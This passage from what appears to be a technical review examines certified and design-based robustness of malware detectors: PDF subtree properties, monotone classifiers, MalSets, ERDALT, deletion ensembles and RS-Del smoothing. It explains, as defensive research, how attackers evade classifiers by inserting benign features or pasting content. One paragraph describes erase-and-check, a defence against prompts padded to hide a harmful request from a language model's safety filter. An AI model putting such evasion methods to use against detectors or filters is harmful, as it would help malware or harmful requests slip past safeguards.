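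A likely reason is that a network can recognise malware by what it contains or by what it lacks. Suppose $s$ is 1 if the file runs a script on opening, $m$ is 1 if it has /Metadata, and $t$ is 1 if it has /StructTreeRoot, an entry that describes the document's logical structure. Chen and colleagues name both entries as common in benign files. A malicious file has $s = 1$ and $m = t = 0$. Three simple rules give it the scores below, where a positive score means malicious.

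| Edit to the malicious file | $s - 0.5$ | $0.5 - m$ | $0.5 + s - m - t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Delete the script | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insert /Metadata | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insert /Metadata and /StructTreeRoot | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The rule $s - 0.5$ depends only on whether the script is present, so one deletion defeats it but no insertion affects it. The rule $0.5 - m$ depends only on whether the metadata is missing, so deletions can't affect it but one insertion defeats it. The baseline network resembles the second rule: it has strong results for deletions and none for insertions. Training on insertions discourages the network from relying on missing entries, which an attacker can supply, and moves it towards the first rule.

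The rule in the last column spreads its evidence over three root subtrees, so no single deletion or insertion defeats it, but two insertions do. Similarly, Robust A+B has certificates for A and B but none for insertions within 41 subtrees. The rule also raises a false alarm on a harmless file with no script, no metadata and no structure entry, which it scores 0.5. No rule with property A could avoid this, because that file has the same features as the malicious one with its script deleted.

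This explanation rests on an analogy, and confirming it would require checking the trained networks' weights to see which paths each network relies on.

Adding property E to the training removes most of the weakness to scattered insertions but more than triples the false positive rate. Robust A+B+E has a VRA of about 89% on D and E, and its VRA on B rises from 91.86% to 99.00%. Its VRA on C falls from 85.28% to 58.58%, but it still classified 90.66% of files correctly under attack, almost the same as Robust A+B (91.04%), so most of that drop may come from the bounds.

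### The price in false alarms

Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from false alarms. Robust A+B misclassified 16 of the 6,146 test files, and 15 of those were benign files that it labeled malicious. No network in the table missed more than two malicious files, and the baseline missed one.

| Trained on | False alarms among 2,698 benign files |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 2 |
| A: delete within one subtree | 9 |
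| C: delete within two | 28 |
| B: insert within one | 16 |
| D: insert within 41 | 62 |
| E: insert anywhere | 52 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A, B and E | 51 |

A larger distance leads to more false alarms, as expected from the argument about regions that reach benign files. Insertions cause more false alarms than deletions at the same distance. Combining A with B causes no measurable increase over B alone, while adding E causes 36 more false alarms.

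Robust E is the exception to the pattern. Its region contains Robust D's, yet it has ten fewer false alarms. This may be because the loop used 42 boxes per malicious file for Robust D and one for Robust E, so far more of Robust D's training was on worst cases. Only one training run is reported for each, so the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs.

Fifteen false alarms are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 0.9%. Even the lower end is several times the baseline's observed rate of 0.07%, so the increase is real, but its size is uncertain because the counts are small.

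The loss in accuracy is small compared with other results. Chen and colleagues cite an Android malware classifier whose false positive rate rose to 67% after adversarial training, as well as the 85% for PDF files mentioned earlier. They attribute their better result to their choice of small, structured regions. Their own adversarial baselines support this, since all five had false positive rates of 0.15% or less. They also cite a verified image network with a VRA of only 21.78% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The PDF problem is easier in at least two ways. Malicious and benign files in Contagio differ so much that even ordinary training separates them almost perfectly, and the guarantee applies to only one of the two classes, whereas an image classifier has to defend all of its classes. On a collection where malware looks more like ordinary documents, training for the same properties could reduce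 accuracy much more.

### Reading the headline figure

The abstract claims an average VRA of 92.27% over three properties, along with the 99.74% accuracy and 0.56% false positive rate of Robust A+B. The figure is the mean of that network's results for A, B and C:

$$\frac{99.68 + 91.86 + 85.28}{3} = 92.27.$$

The calculation is correct, but the average depends on which properties are included. It would be 95.77% over the two properties the network trained on, but 55.36% over all five in the table because the network has no certificates for D or E.

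This average also doesn't measure the share of files with all three guarantees, which matters to someone who wants a file to withstand each kind of edit. Property C implies property A, so a file with certificates for B and C has all three. The share with both is at least $91.86 + 85.28 - 100 = 77.14\%$ and at most 85.28%.

The paper's conclusion wrongly gives the best model's VRA as 99.68% for insertion and 85.28% for deletion. Both figures are for deletion, at distances one and two respectively. The slides by Chen and colleagues correctly give 91.86% for insertion and 99.68% for deletion.

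### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all later work on certified training concerns images. Kaulen and colleagues compared four of the main methods on standard small-image datasets, allowing every pixel value to change by up to $\varepsilon$. All four use plain intervals, a technique called interval bound propagation (IBP). These are the loosest bounds described in the previous section, but training with them currently gives the best results, which Kaulen and colleagues call surprising. The methods differ in how they soften the worst-case loss.

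| Method | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| IBP | Ordinary loss plus interval-bound loss, with weights that shift towards the bound as training goes on |
| CROWN-IBP | The same, but with tighter linear bounds on the final output for part of the training |
| SABR | Interval-bound loss on a small box around a point that an attack has found |
| MTL-IBP | $\alpha$ times the interval-bound loss plus $1 - \alpha$ times the attack-based loss |

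The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

Each method has settings that trade accuracy for certificates. Earlier papers usually reported one choice of settings per method, so their comparisons depend on that choice. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training configurations per method and data set and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Most published results were worse than the same methods achieved with better tuning. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy over its best earlier results on one test. At small radii, SABR was better for ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for certificates. At the larger radius of $8/255$, the methods were close together and plain IBP was still among the best. Kaulen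 and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set had made earlier results look better than they were.

Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings on images may not hold for other kinds of region, and subtree boxes are very different from pixel boxes because they let some features vary freely and fix all the others. Still, their work suggests that the PDF results show only one of several possible trade-offs between false alarms and certificates, and nobody has measured the others. Chen and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight. For IBP, Kaulen and colleagues found that this weighting, and the way it changes during training, was among the settings that mattered most. More weight on the ordinary loss might give a network with fewer than 15 false alarms and somewhat fewer certificates, or perhaps just as many.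 At 84 minutes per network, a search of 300 configurations for properties A and B would take about two and a half weeks on the original desktop computer.

None of the newer methods seems to cover subtree properties. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier robustness methods for images and malware. Every certified malware detector in the list, including the paper's own, takes a vote over randomly or systematically altered copies of the input, and none trains a network on verifier bounds. The list omits Chen's PDF classifier, so other work may be missing too. One listed detector, *CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024), handles PDF files and uses randomized smoothing. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) builds the guarantee into the model's architecture, so the model doesn't have to be trained for it.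 VAPD, a PDF malware detector that Ming, Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025, flags files that it cannot reconstruct well and reaches 99.54% accuracy, but they measured its robustness with four attack frameworks, which gives an ERA and no certificate.

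## Can the guarantee be built into the classifier's design?

Some classifiers need neither certified training nor a verifier, because their structure rules out certain evasions whatever parameters training produces. The best-known example is the monotone classifier, whose malicious score can never fall when someone adds a feature. The three insertion properties (B, D and E) therefore hold at every malicious file it detects.

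### Monotone classifiers

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes a monotone classifier for Windows programs built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about a program's features that ends in a number, and the classifier adds up the numbers from all its trees. Ordinary training picks the numbers that best fit the data. Monotone training also requires that, at every question, the numbers on the "present" side be no lower than those on the "absent" side. Adding a feature then cannot lower any tree's output, so it cannot lower the sum.

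A neural network can be monotone too. ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so if no weight in the network is negative, adding features can never lower the score. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts from such a network and then loosens the restriction to regain accuracy.

The guarantee is useful only where features are easy to add and hard to remove, or the reverse. Incer and colleagues therefore assessed how easily an attacker could change each feature of an earlier detector. Stripping a digital signature from a program is easy, but getting a trusted company to sign malware is hard. Importing an extra library function is easy, but removing one that the malware uses is hard. Both kinds of feature fit a monotone classifier, once the signature feature is reversed. Network addresses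 do not fit, because an attacker can change them at will. Incer and colleagues kept eight of the thirteen feature categories.

They trained and tested the classifier on more than a million programs. At a false positive rate of 1%, it had a temporal detection rate (the share of malware it catches when the test files are newer than the training files) of 62%. This is about 13% lower than the rate of an ordinary classifier that uses all thirteen feature categories, so the loss comes from the discarded features as well as from monotonicity. Microsoft credits this work in its explanation of monotonic models and notes that attackers routinely add clean features to malware to mislead ordinary models. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of what a program does while it runs. A new line in the log can never lower the predicted probability of malware,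 so the detector never withdraws an alarm.

Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on their PDF files, using trees that ask at most two questions in a row.

| Number of trees | Accuracy (%) | FPR (%) | VRA for B, D and E: insertions (%) | VRA for A: delete in 1 (%) | VRA for C: delete in 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.91 | 1.89 | 98.91 | 5.74 | 0 |
| 100 | 99.04 | 1.78 | 99.04 | 7.67 | 0 |
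| 1,000 | 99.06 | 1.78 | 99.06 | 8.78 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 99.06 | 1.78 | 99.06 | 8.78 | 0 |

The insertion figures are the test accuracy, since the guarantee holds for any malware that a monotone classifier detects. They are probably a little too low, because accuracy also counts mistakes on benign files. With 1,000 trees, the accuracy corresponds to 58 errors among 6,146 files, and 48 of those errors are false alarms. The classifier therefore misses 10 of the 3,448 malicious files, so the insertion guarantee should hold for about 99.7% of the malware.

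Better training cannot remove the cause of the low deletion figures. Deleting /OpenAction from the four-object example file leaves a catalogue entry and one plain page, whose paths appear in nearly every PDF. A monotone classifier that labelled this remainder malicious would also have to label nearly every ordinary document malicious. Robust E is not under this constraint because its guarantee applies only around malicious files, and its VRA on property A is 62.68%.

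A monotone score is lowest at the lower bounds of a box, so running the classifier once, on the file without the subtree, gives an exact result for the whole box, with no error from loose bounds. More than nine in ten malicious files have a root subtree whose deletion changes the label to benign. In many cases the deleted subtree probably holds the exploit, in which case benign is the correct label.

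The false positive rate is a more serious drawback. On the university traffic described earlier, a rate of 1.78% would produce about 1,775 false alarms against 297 malicious files, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

Monotone classifiers lose accuracy because benign features cannot lower the score, even in an unaltered benign file. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) try to recover the lost accuracy with a better representation of the features. Their detector, MalSets, works on Android apps, where each feature is a string such as the name of a permission the app requests.

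In an ordinary network, the first layer adds up the weights of all the features present. Ten benign features with a weight of −0.5 each can therefore cancel a malicious feature with a weight of 3. MalSets takes a maximum instead. A neural network $\phi$ turns each string $s$ into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest number in each position $j$ over the app's set of strings $S$:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad \text{score}(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

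Adding strings to $S$ can raise a maximum but never lower it, and no weight $w_j$ is negative, so the score cannot fall. The network $\phi$ may have weights of either sign, which is less restrictive than requiring every weight to be non-negative. MalSets also uses a general text encoder, so it can handle strings that did not occur in training. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year.

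They trained on apps from 2021, updated the detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on the 30 months up to December 2024. They report state-of-the-art detection on unmodified apps, and say that none of five attacks evaded MalSets. The attacks only added features, by grafting up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious one, so their failure follows from the proof and adds little evidence. The detection result is more informative, but it comes from one kind of Android feature. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise features.

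### The features have to be monotone too

These proofs concern feature lists. They apply to files only if no edit the attacker makes can remove a feature, and PDF path features don't meet this condition. In the earlier example, adding a /Metadata entry that refers to the exploit's stream makes two features drop to 0, so a monotone classifier's insertion guarantee of about 99% does not cover that edit.

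Let $\phi$ now be the program that extracts the features, and let $M$ be the set of transformations available to the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no transformations from $M$ can change its answer from malicious to benign. They prove that a detector is robust if its classifier is monotone and no transformation in $M$ lowers any feature.

They also prove a kind of converse. For any robust detector with classifier $f$, there are functions $g$ and $h$ such that

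$$f \circ \phi = (f \circ h) \circ (g \circ \phi),$$

where $f \circ h$ is monotone. In words, one can process the features further with $g$ and then get the same answers from a monotone classifier. Restricting oneself to monotone classifiers therefore costs nothing in principle, provided the features are right.

The theorem doesn't help anyone find those features, because the proof builds $g$ by ranking feature lists by the detector's own score. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the attacker's transformations never lower a robust detector's score, while the definition of robustness only rules out a change of label. With a threshold of 0.5, a robust detector's score could still fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Ranking by label fixes the proof, because if $g$ is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, no allowed transformation turns a 1 into a 0.

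For insertions into PDF feature lists, a classifier with property E at some collection of malicious files has a monotone equivalent, which calls a file malicious exactly when it contains all the paths of at least one file in the collection. The monotone classifier catches the whole collection. It raises no more false alarms than the original, because property E requires the original to call every file malicious that the monotone one does. Consistent with this, Robust E has a false positive rate of 1.93%, close to that of the monotone trees.

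### ERDALT

Gimenez and colleagues base their detector ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) on the theorem and learn $g$ from examples of attacks. Here $g$ is a linear layer $L$, which only computes weighted sums of the features, and a monotone network follows it.

For each attack example, they record the perturbation vector $\delta$, the features of the altered program minus those of the original. Training pushes every entry of $L(\delta)$ to be zero or higher. If this succeeds for every vector the attacker can cause, the detector is robust. An altered program $P'$ differs from the original $P$ by a sum of such vectors, and because $L$ is linear,

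$$L(\phi(P')) - L(\phi(P)) = \sum_i L(\delta_i) \ge 0.$$

The monotone network then receives inputs that have only risen, so its score cannot fall.

If an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with its near-equivalent CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. Neither count is a suitable feature for a monotone classifier when the attacker can swap in both directions. But their sum stays the same, and $L$ can learn to use it.

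This would work less well with yes/no features like PDF paths. Suppose an attacker moves a script from /OpenAction to a page. If the page had no script before, one path disappears and another appears, and the new path's weight can make up for the lost one's in the sum. If the page already had a script, the /OpenAction path disappears and nothing replaces it. $L$ must then give the lost path a weight of zero or less, so that path can't count as evidence of malware.

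The proof needs every perturbation vector the attacker could cause, but in practice the training data contain only some of them. Gimenez and colleagues had 1,033 attack examples, and they describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

To test it, they trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs and ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. In the table, robustness is the share of the 200 that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. Detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features, and the "filtered" set keeps only the features whose values no attack example had lowered.

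| Detector | Features | AUC (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2 | 100 |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER, filtered | 86.7 | 100 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | EMBER, filtered | 95.2 | 100 |
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0 | 96.0 |
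| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5 | 100 |

Monotone trees on EMBER features were no more robust than ordinary trees. Some of those features are proportions, such as the share of each character in the program's readable text, and an attacker can lower them by adding other text.

On the filtered features, the monotone trees, unlike the random forest, have a proof against the known perturbations. But the forest's AUC is 8.5 points higher, and no attack in the test evaded it either. ERDALT improved on an ordinary neural network in both columns. Adversarial training of ordinary trees did better still, with an AUC of 97.6% and about 95% of attacks failing. Each test used 200 programs, so the difference between 95% and 96% is two programs.

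### Deleting each subtree and classifying again

Chen and colleagues also tried Ensemble A+B, a design that can use any PDF classifier as its base learner. It makes several copies of a file, each with a different root subtree deleted, and classifies the file as malicious if the base learner classifies any copy as malicious.

To see why this stops an insertion, suppose an attacker turns a malicious file $x$ into $x'$ by inserting material within one root subtree, $k$. One of the copies of $x'$ lacks subtree $k$, and there are two cases:

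- If $x$ had no subtree $k$, this copy is identical to $x$.
- If $x$ already had a subtree $k$ and the attacker enlarged it, this copy is $x$ without subtree $k$.

So property B holds at $x$ if the base learner classifies both $x$ and every version of $x$ that lacks one root subtree as malicious. The size and content of the insertion don't matter, because the ensemble classifies a copy without it. The guarantee holds even if the base learner is very weak against insertions. In this case, a gradient attack within one subtree fooled the base learner on every file.

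The base learner has to handle missing subtrees, so Chen and colleagues trained it on malicious and benign files, each with one subtree deleted. Training took two minutes. The ensemble reached 99.87% accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.26%. That is seven false alarms, compared with 15 for Robust A+B.

| Design | A: delete in 1 | B: insert in 1 | C: delete in 2 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert anywhere |
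|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A+B | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 99.97% for property B is the share of malicious files that the ensemble detects. It is not a verified figure, because the proof requires more than detection. The ensemble may detect $x$ only because the base learner flags the copy without /Pages, even though it classifies $x$ itself as benign. An insertion could then defeat the ensemble. The proof's condition would be easy to check by running the base learner on the 3,416 test files and their 15,672 versions with one subtree deleted.

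The result for property A suggests that the true figure for property B is also high. For each subtree an attacker might delete, Chen and colleagues looked for a second subtree such that the base learner provably flags everything in the box covering deletions in both. If these boxes let both subtrees vary in full, as the boxes for property C do, each one contains the original file and the file without the first subtree. The proof of B requires the base learner to flag these files, so at least 97.22% of the malware would have property B.

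Property C falls to 7.43%, probably because too little of the file remains. A malicious file in this collection has only four or five subtrees, and the attacker deletes two and the ensemble deletes one more.

Deleting one subtree can undo insertions in that subtree only. To undo insertions in two, the ensemble would have to classify a copy of the file with each possible pair deleted, which means 45 copies for a file with ten root subtrees. To undo insertions in 41, it would have to keep just one subtree at a time, as Ensemble D does. Ensemble D classifies each root subtree alone and labels the file malicious if it classifies any of them as malicious, much as MalSets takes a maximum over strings.

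An attacker who only adds new subtrees cannot stop the classifier from detecting a subtree it already flags as malicious. But properties B, D and E also let the attacker enlarge existing subtrees, for instance by adding entries next to the script in /OpenAction. The base learner then has to be robust to insertions by itself, and Ensemble D, despite its 99.95% accuracy, has no certificates. Chen and colleagues explain that learning the subtrees in the training data does not make the base learner robust to arbitrary changes in them.

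The zeros may exaggerate the failure for the smallest edits. If the base learner flags two different root subtrees of a file, an attacker who can change only one of them leaves the other intact, so the file has properties A and B. The check Chen and colleagues describe does not use this argument.

Erase-and-check, a defence for language models, applies the same reasoning to prompts. It erases parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request when it appears alone, an attacker cannot hide the request by adding a limited amount of text.

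### Guarantees for all inputs

A deletion ensemble's guarantee holds only for files where the base learner gives the right answers. A monotone classifier's guarantee is global, but it covers only one property. In their 2021 paper on verified global properties, Chen and colleagues developed a way to train classifiers to satisfy several global properties at once.

Their classifier is a collection of rules. Each rule has conditions and a number, and the score is the sum of the numbers from the rules whose conditions hold. One rule in their detector for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency adds −1.99 if the site doesn't use WebAssembly (a format for fast code) and runs at most one background thread. The detector labels a site malicious if its score is zero or more. Rules like these can represent any set of decision trees, with one rule for each leaf.

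Some of the properties concern low-cost features, which an attacker can set to almost any value at little expense, such as the number of tweets an account has posted.

| Property | Requirement for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $x'$ differs only by a higher value of a given feature, its score is not lower (or, for some features, not higher) |
| Stability | If only one given feature differs, the scores differ by at most $c$ |
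| High confidence | If $x$ is malicious with a probability of at least 98% and only low-cost features differ, $x'$ is malicious |
| Redundancy | As for high confidence, but with several groups of low-cost features, and $x'$ may be benign only if every group has changed |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature differs by more than $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, the scores differ by at most $c\varepsilon$ |

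High confidence and redundancy protect only inputs that the classifier rates as clearly malicious, so they don't force it to give every input the same label.

To choose directions for the monotone features, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 offers to sell Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with more followers cost more, so the score may only fall as the number of followers rises, and a spammer has to pay to lower it.

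The verifier does not start from a particular input, so it treats both $x$ and $x'$ as unknown. It creates a yes/no variable for every condition and every rule, once for $x$ and once for $x'$, and adds constraints that keep the variables consistent (a value below 5 is also below 7). It then adds the constraint that the property fails and passes the problem to an integer programming solver. If there is no solution, the property holds for all inputs. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample.

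Training alternates between a booster, which adds a tree to improve accuracy, and a fixer, which repairs the classifier until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. Suppose that sites with WebAssembly score 1.2 with one background thread and 0.7 with three, although adding threads should never lower the score. The verifier returns this pair as a counterexample, and the fixer adds the constraint that the first score must not exceed the second. The nearest values that satisfy it are 0.95 for both, and training continues under this constraint and all earlier ones. Training can fail if the constraints contradict each other, but any classifier it returns has all the required properties.

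Chen and colleagues enforced all five properties on a 15-feature classifier for Twitter spam accounts. It caught 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for ordinary boosted trees, and its false positive rate was 2.4%, compared with 2.3%. On the cryptocurrency data, enforcing four properties together left the detection rate at 100% but raised the false positive rate from 0.3% to 3.2%.

The protection the five properties give depends on their constants. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9. For Twitter accounts the stability constant is 8, so changing one low-cost feature could still move a score from 4 to −4 and change the label. The small neighbourhood property allows the score to change by 5. High confidence and redundancy rule out a change of label, but not for a spam account that the classifier rates at 97%.

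A global property still holds when malware changes, unlike a VRA measured on a test set. However, it only limits what an attacker gains by editing a file, so it doesn't help if the classifier already misses the new malware. The monotone classifier of Incer and colleagues missed 38% of the malware in its temporal test, and attackers would not have needed to add anything to those files to evade it.

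Defenders also have to retrain as data changes. A monotone design keeps its guarantee through every update, as MalSets' monthly updates show, but the booster and fixer have to produce a new proof each time. Their median training time was 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for a larger set of spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. When monotonicity is the only guarantee needed, the specialised method also works better. Monotone boosted trees caught 86.7% of spam accounts with a false positive rate of 2.7%, compared with 83.2% and 3.2% for the rule-based classifier.

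The largest classifier in these tests has 25 features, while the PDF detector has 3,514. If the method could scale that far, one could treat all the paths under one root key as low-cost and enforce the high confidence property for each key. This would cover replacements within one subtree, which properties A to E do not. But an ordinary report with an exploit added under /OpenAction differs from the original in only one subtree. To avoid a false alarm on the original, the classifier would have to give the infected report less than 98% confidence, so the guarantee would not apply to the infected report.

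## Can a guarantee come from voting over randomly deleted copies?

Ensemble A+B, the detector that deletes each root subtree in turn, needs a separate copy of the file for every deletion that might undo an attack. The number of copies grows quickly once an attacker can edit several places. Randomized smoothing draws the copies at random instead. A base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. Two similar files produce similar collections of random copies, so the votes on them can't differ by much. This is true of any base classifier, so the proof doesn't depend on a network's weights.

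For images, the random change is Gaussian noise, a small bell-curve error in every pixel value. That makes no sense for a file made of bytes or named objects, because a name like /OpenAction has no slightly larger value. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes symbols instead, which also allows it to compare files of different lengths.

### A bound from the longest common subsequence

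Let $x$ be a sequence of symbols, such as the bytes of a program. RS-Del deletes each symbol independently with probability $p$ and keeps the rest in order. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the base classifier labels the result malicious. The smoothed classifier labels $x$ malicious if $\mu$ reaches a threshold, here one half.

Suppose an attacker turns $x$ into $x'$. Their longest common subsequence is the longest sequence you can get from both files by deleting symbols. For ABCD and AXCDE, it is ACD. Let $a$ be the number of symbols of $x$ outside this subsequence, and $b$ the number of symbols of $x'$ outside it. In the example, $a = 1$ (the B) and $b = 2$ (the X and the E).

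With probability $p^a$, the random deletion removes all $a$ extra symbols of $x$, and what remains is a random remnant of the common part. Let $q$ be the probability that the base classifier labels such a remnant malicious. The other copies of $x$ contribute at most $1 - p^a$ to the vote, so

$$\mu \le p^a q + (1 - p^a), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p^a q \ge \mu - 1 + p^a.$$

For $x'$, the deletion removes all $b$ extra symbols with probability $p^b$, and the remnant then has exactly the same distribution. The malicious share $\mu'$ for the edited file is therefore at least $p^b q$, which gives

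$$\mu' \ge p^{\,b-a}\left(\mu - 1 + p^a\right).$$

Huang and colleagues write the same bound in terms of the two files' lengths. Their exponents are $|x'| - |x|$, which equals $b - a$, and $\tfrac12(d + |x| - |x'|)$, which equals $a$, where $d = a + b$ is the total number of symbols outside the common part of the two files. The bound covers insertions and substitutions even though the smoothing only deletes symbols, because deletion can leave the same sequence in both files.

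The bound is pessimistic because it treats every copy of $x'$ that still contains one of the attacker's symbols as if the base classifier called it benign. According to Huang and colleagues, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the usual statistical tool for a tighter bound, is intractable for edit distance.

The table gives the bound for $p = 0.97$ and $\mu = 0.95$. An insertion raises $b$ by one, a deletion raises $a$ by one, and a substitution raises both.

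| The attacker may | Lower bound on $\mu'$ after $r$ edits | Largest $r$ that keeps it at one half or more |
|---|---|---|
| Insert only | $p^r \mu$ | 21 |
| Delete only | $1 - (1-\mu)/p^r$ | 75 |
| Insert, delete and substitute | $\mu - 1 + p^r$ | 19 |

Deletions are the easiest to certify because every copy of the shortened file is also a possible copy of the original.

The radius table in *RS-Del* lists the figures the other way round, with 75 for insertions and 21 for deletions, because it counts the edits that lead from $x'$ to $x$. That direction suits a defender, who sees only the file after the attack. If $\mu$ is 0.95 for the received file and the sender inserted at most 75 symbols, then the original had the same label. The limit is 21 insertions when someone measures $\mu$ on the original file and asks how many insertions are guaranteed not to change its label.

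### Estimating the vote, and a ceiling on the radius

Computing $\mu$ exactly would mean classifying up to $2^n$ copies of a file with $n$ symbols. Huang and colleagues instead use two separate random samples of copies, one to choose the label and the other to compute a lower confidence bound on the share of copies with that label. This bound replaces $\mu$ in the formulas, and the classifier abstains if it falls below the threshold. Because the copies are sampled at random, a certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Ordinary classifiers do badly on files with most of their content missing, so Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on files with random deletions.

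However strong the vote, the deletion rate limits the radius. Even if the base classifier labels every copy malicious, the bound for all edits is $p^r$, which stays above one half only while

$$r \le \frac{\log 0.5}{\log p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

Covering more edits therefore means deleting more of the file. Huang and colleagues showed how far this can go by smoothing MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes, and testing it on two collections of Windows programs. The table compares their results on the first, Sleipnir2, with the ceiling from the formula.

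| Deletion rate | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9 | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8 | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4 | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

The median file comes within a few bytes of the ceiling in every row, so the vote on it is almost unanimous. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the network still classifies 96.5% of the programs correctly. The VRA, which Huang and colleagues call certified accuracy, is 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Certifying a file takes on the order of a thousand runs of the network, while checking every file within 128 edits would take more than $10^{308}$. Accuracy fell further on the other collection, VTFeed, from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97%, and to 86.9% at 99%.

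A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the collection. Huang and colleagues argue that this radius is still useful, based on a test of YARA, a tool that recognises malware by hand-written rules. In a sample of programs, 83% of the rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most rules with edits of that size.

The threshold need not be one half. Huang and colleagues lowered it for the malicious class at the 99.5% deletion rate, which raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. Under the formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of at most about 5%, so the classifier must call a program malicious when only about one in twenty copies looks malicious. Benign files then get hardly any guarantee, but this matters little because few attackers want a harmless file to look harmful.

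Huang and colleagues also ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them went far outside the certified radius. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks. Against one attack that had no known defence, RS-Del lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

### From strings to trees

A tree becomes a string if one writes an opening symbol with the label where each node begins and a closing bracket where it ends. The tree $a(b(c,d),e)$ turns into

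```
<a  <b  <c >  <d >  >  <e >  >
```

Removing the opening symbol of $b$ and its closing bracket leaves the string for $a(c,d,e)$. This matches node deletion in tree edit distance, where the deleted node's children move up to its parent. Inserting or deleting a node changes two symbols, and relabelling a node changes one. Any nine node edits therefore change at most 18 symbols, so a string radius of 19 certifies robustness to all of them.

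Counting insertions and deletions separately gives a slightly larger certificate. For a fixed number $k$ of node edits, the worst case is $k$ insertions, which leave a malicious share of at least $0.95 \cdot 0.97^{2k}$. This bound is 0.517 for $k = 10$ and 0.486 for $k = 11$, so the certificate covers ten node edits.

But most of the random copies are no longer trees. At a deletion rate of 97%, both brackets of a node survive with probability 0.0009 and exactly one survives with probability 0.058, so there are about 65 stray brackets for every intact node. A network that reads raw symbols can learn from such strings, but a program that extracts structural paths can't parse them.

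Deleting whole nodes, with their children moving up, avoids this. The proof carries over if the matched nodes of an edit mapping replace the common subsequence. Once the deletion has removed all the unmatched or relabelled nodes, both trees have the same remnant. A node then counts as one symbol, and the radii become 19 node edits of any kind, 21 insertions or 75 deletions. The argument also works for unordered dictionary keys if the base classifier ignores their order, and it does not require computing the unordered distance, which is NP-hard. This version follows from the proof, but *RS-Del* deals with byte sequences and does not test it.

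Many malicious PDF files are too small for this method. The example file with the exploit has 12 nodes. A deletion rate of 97% removes every node in 69% of the copies of any 12-node file, malicious or harmless. If the base classifier calls an empty tree benign, at most 31% of the malicious file's copies can be classified as malicious. If it calls an empty tree malicious, every harmless file of this size becomes a false alarm. Keeping four of the 12 nodes on average requires lowering the deletion rate to two thirds, and the guarantee can then cover at most one node edit.

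Pasted pages are a problem for files of any size. Adding 300 bare pages takes 601 node edits, far more than a certificate for ten edits covers. Property B (insertions within one root subtree) still holds, because all the pages are added under /Root/Pages. Even with a unanimous vote, covering the 12,188 objects of the Gmail evasion would need a deletion rate above 99.994%, which leaves about one node in 17,600.

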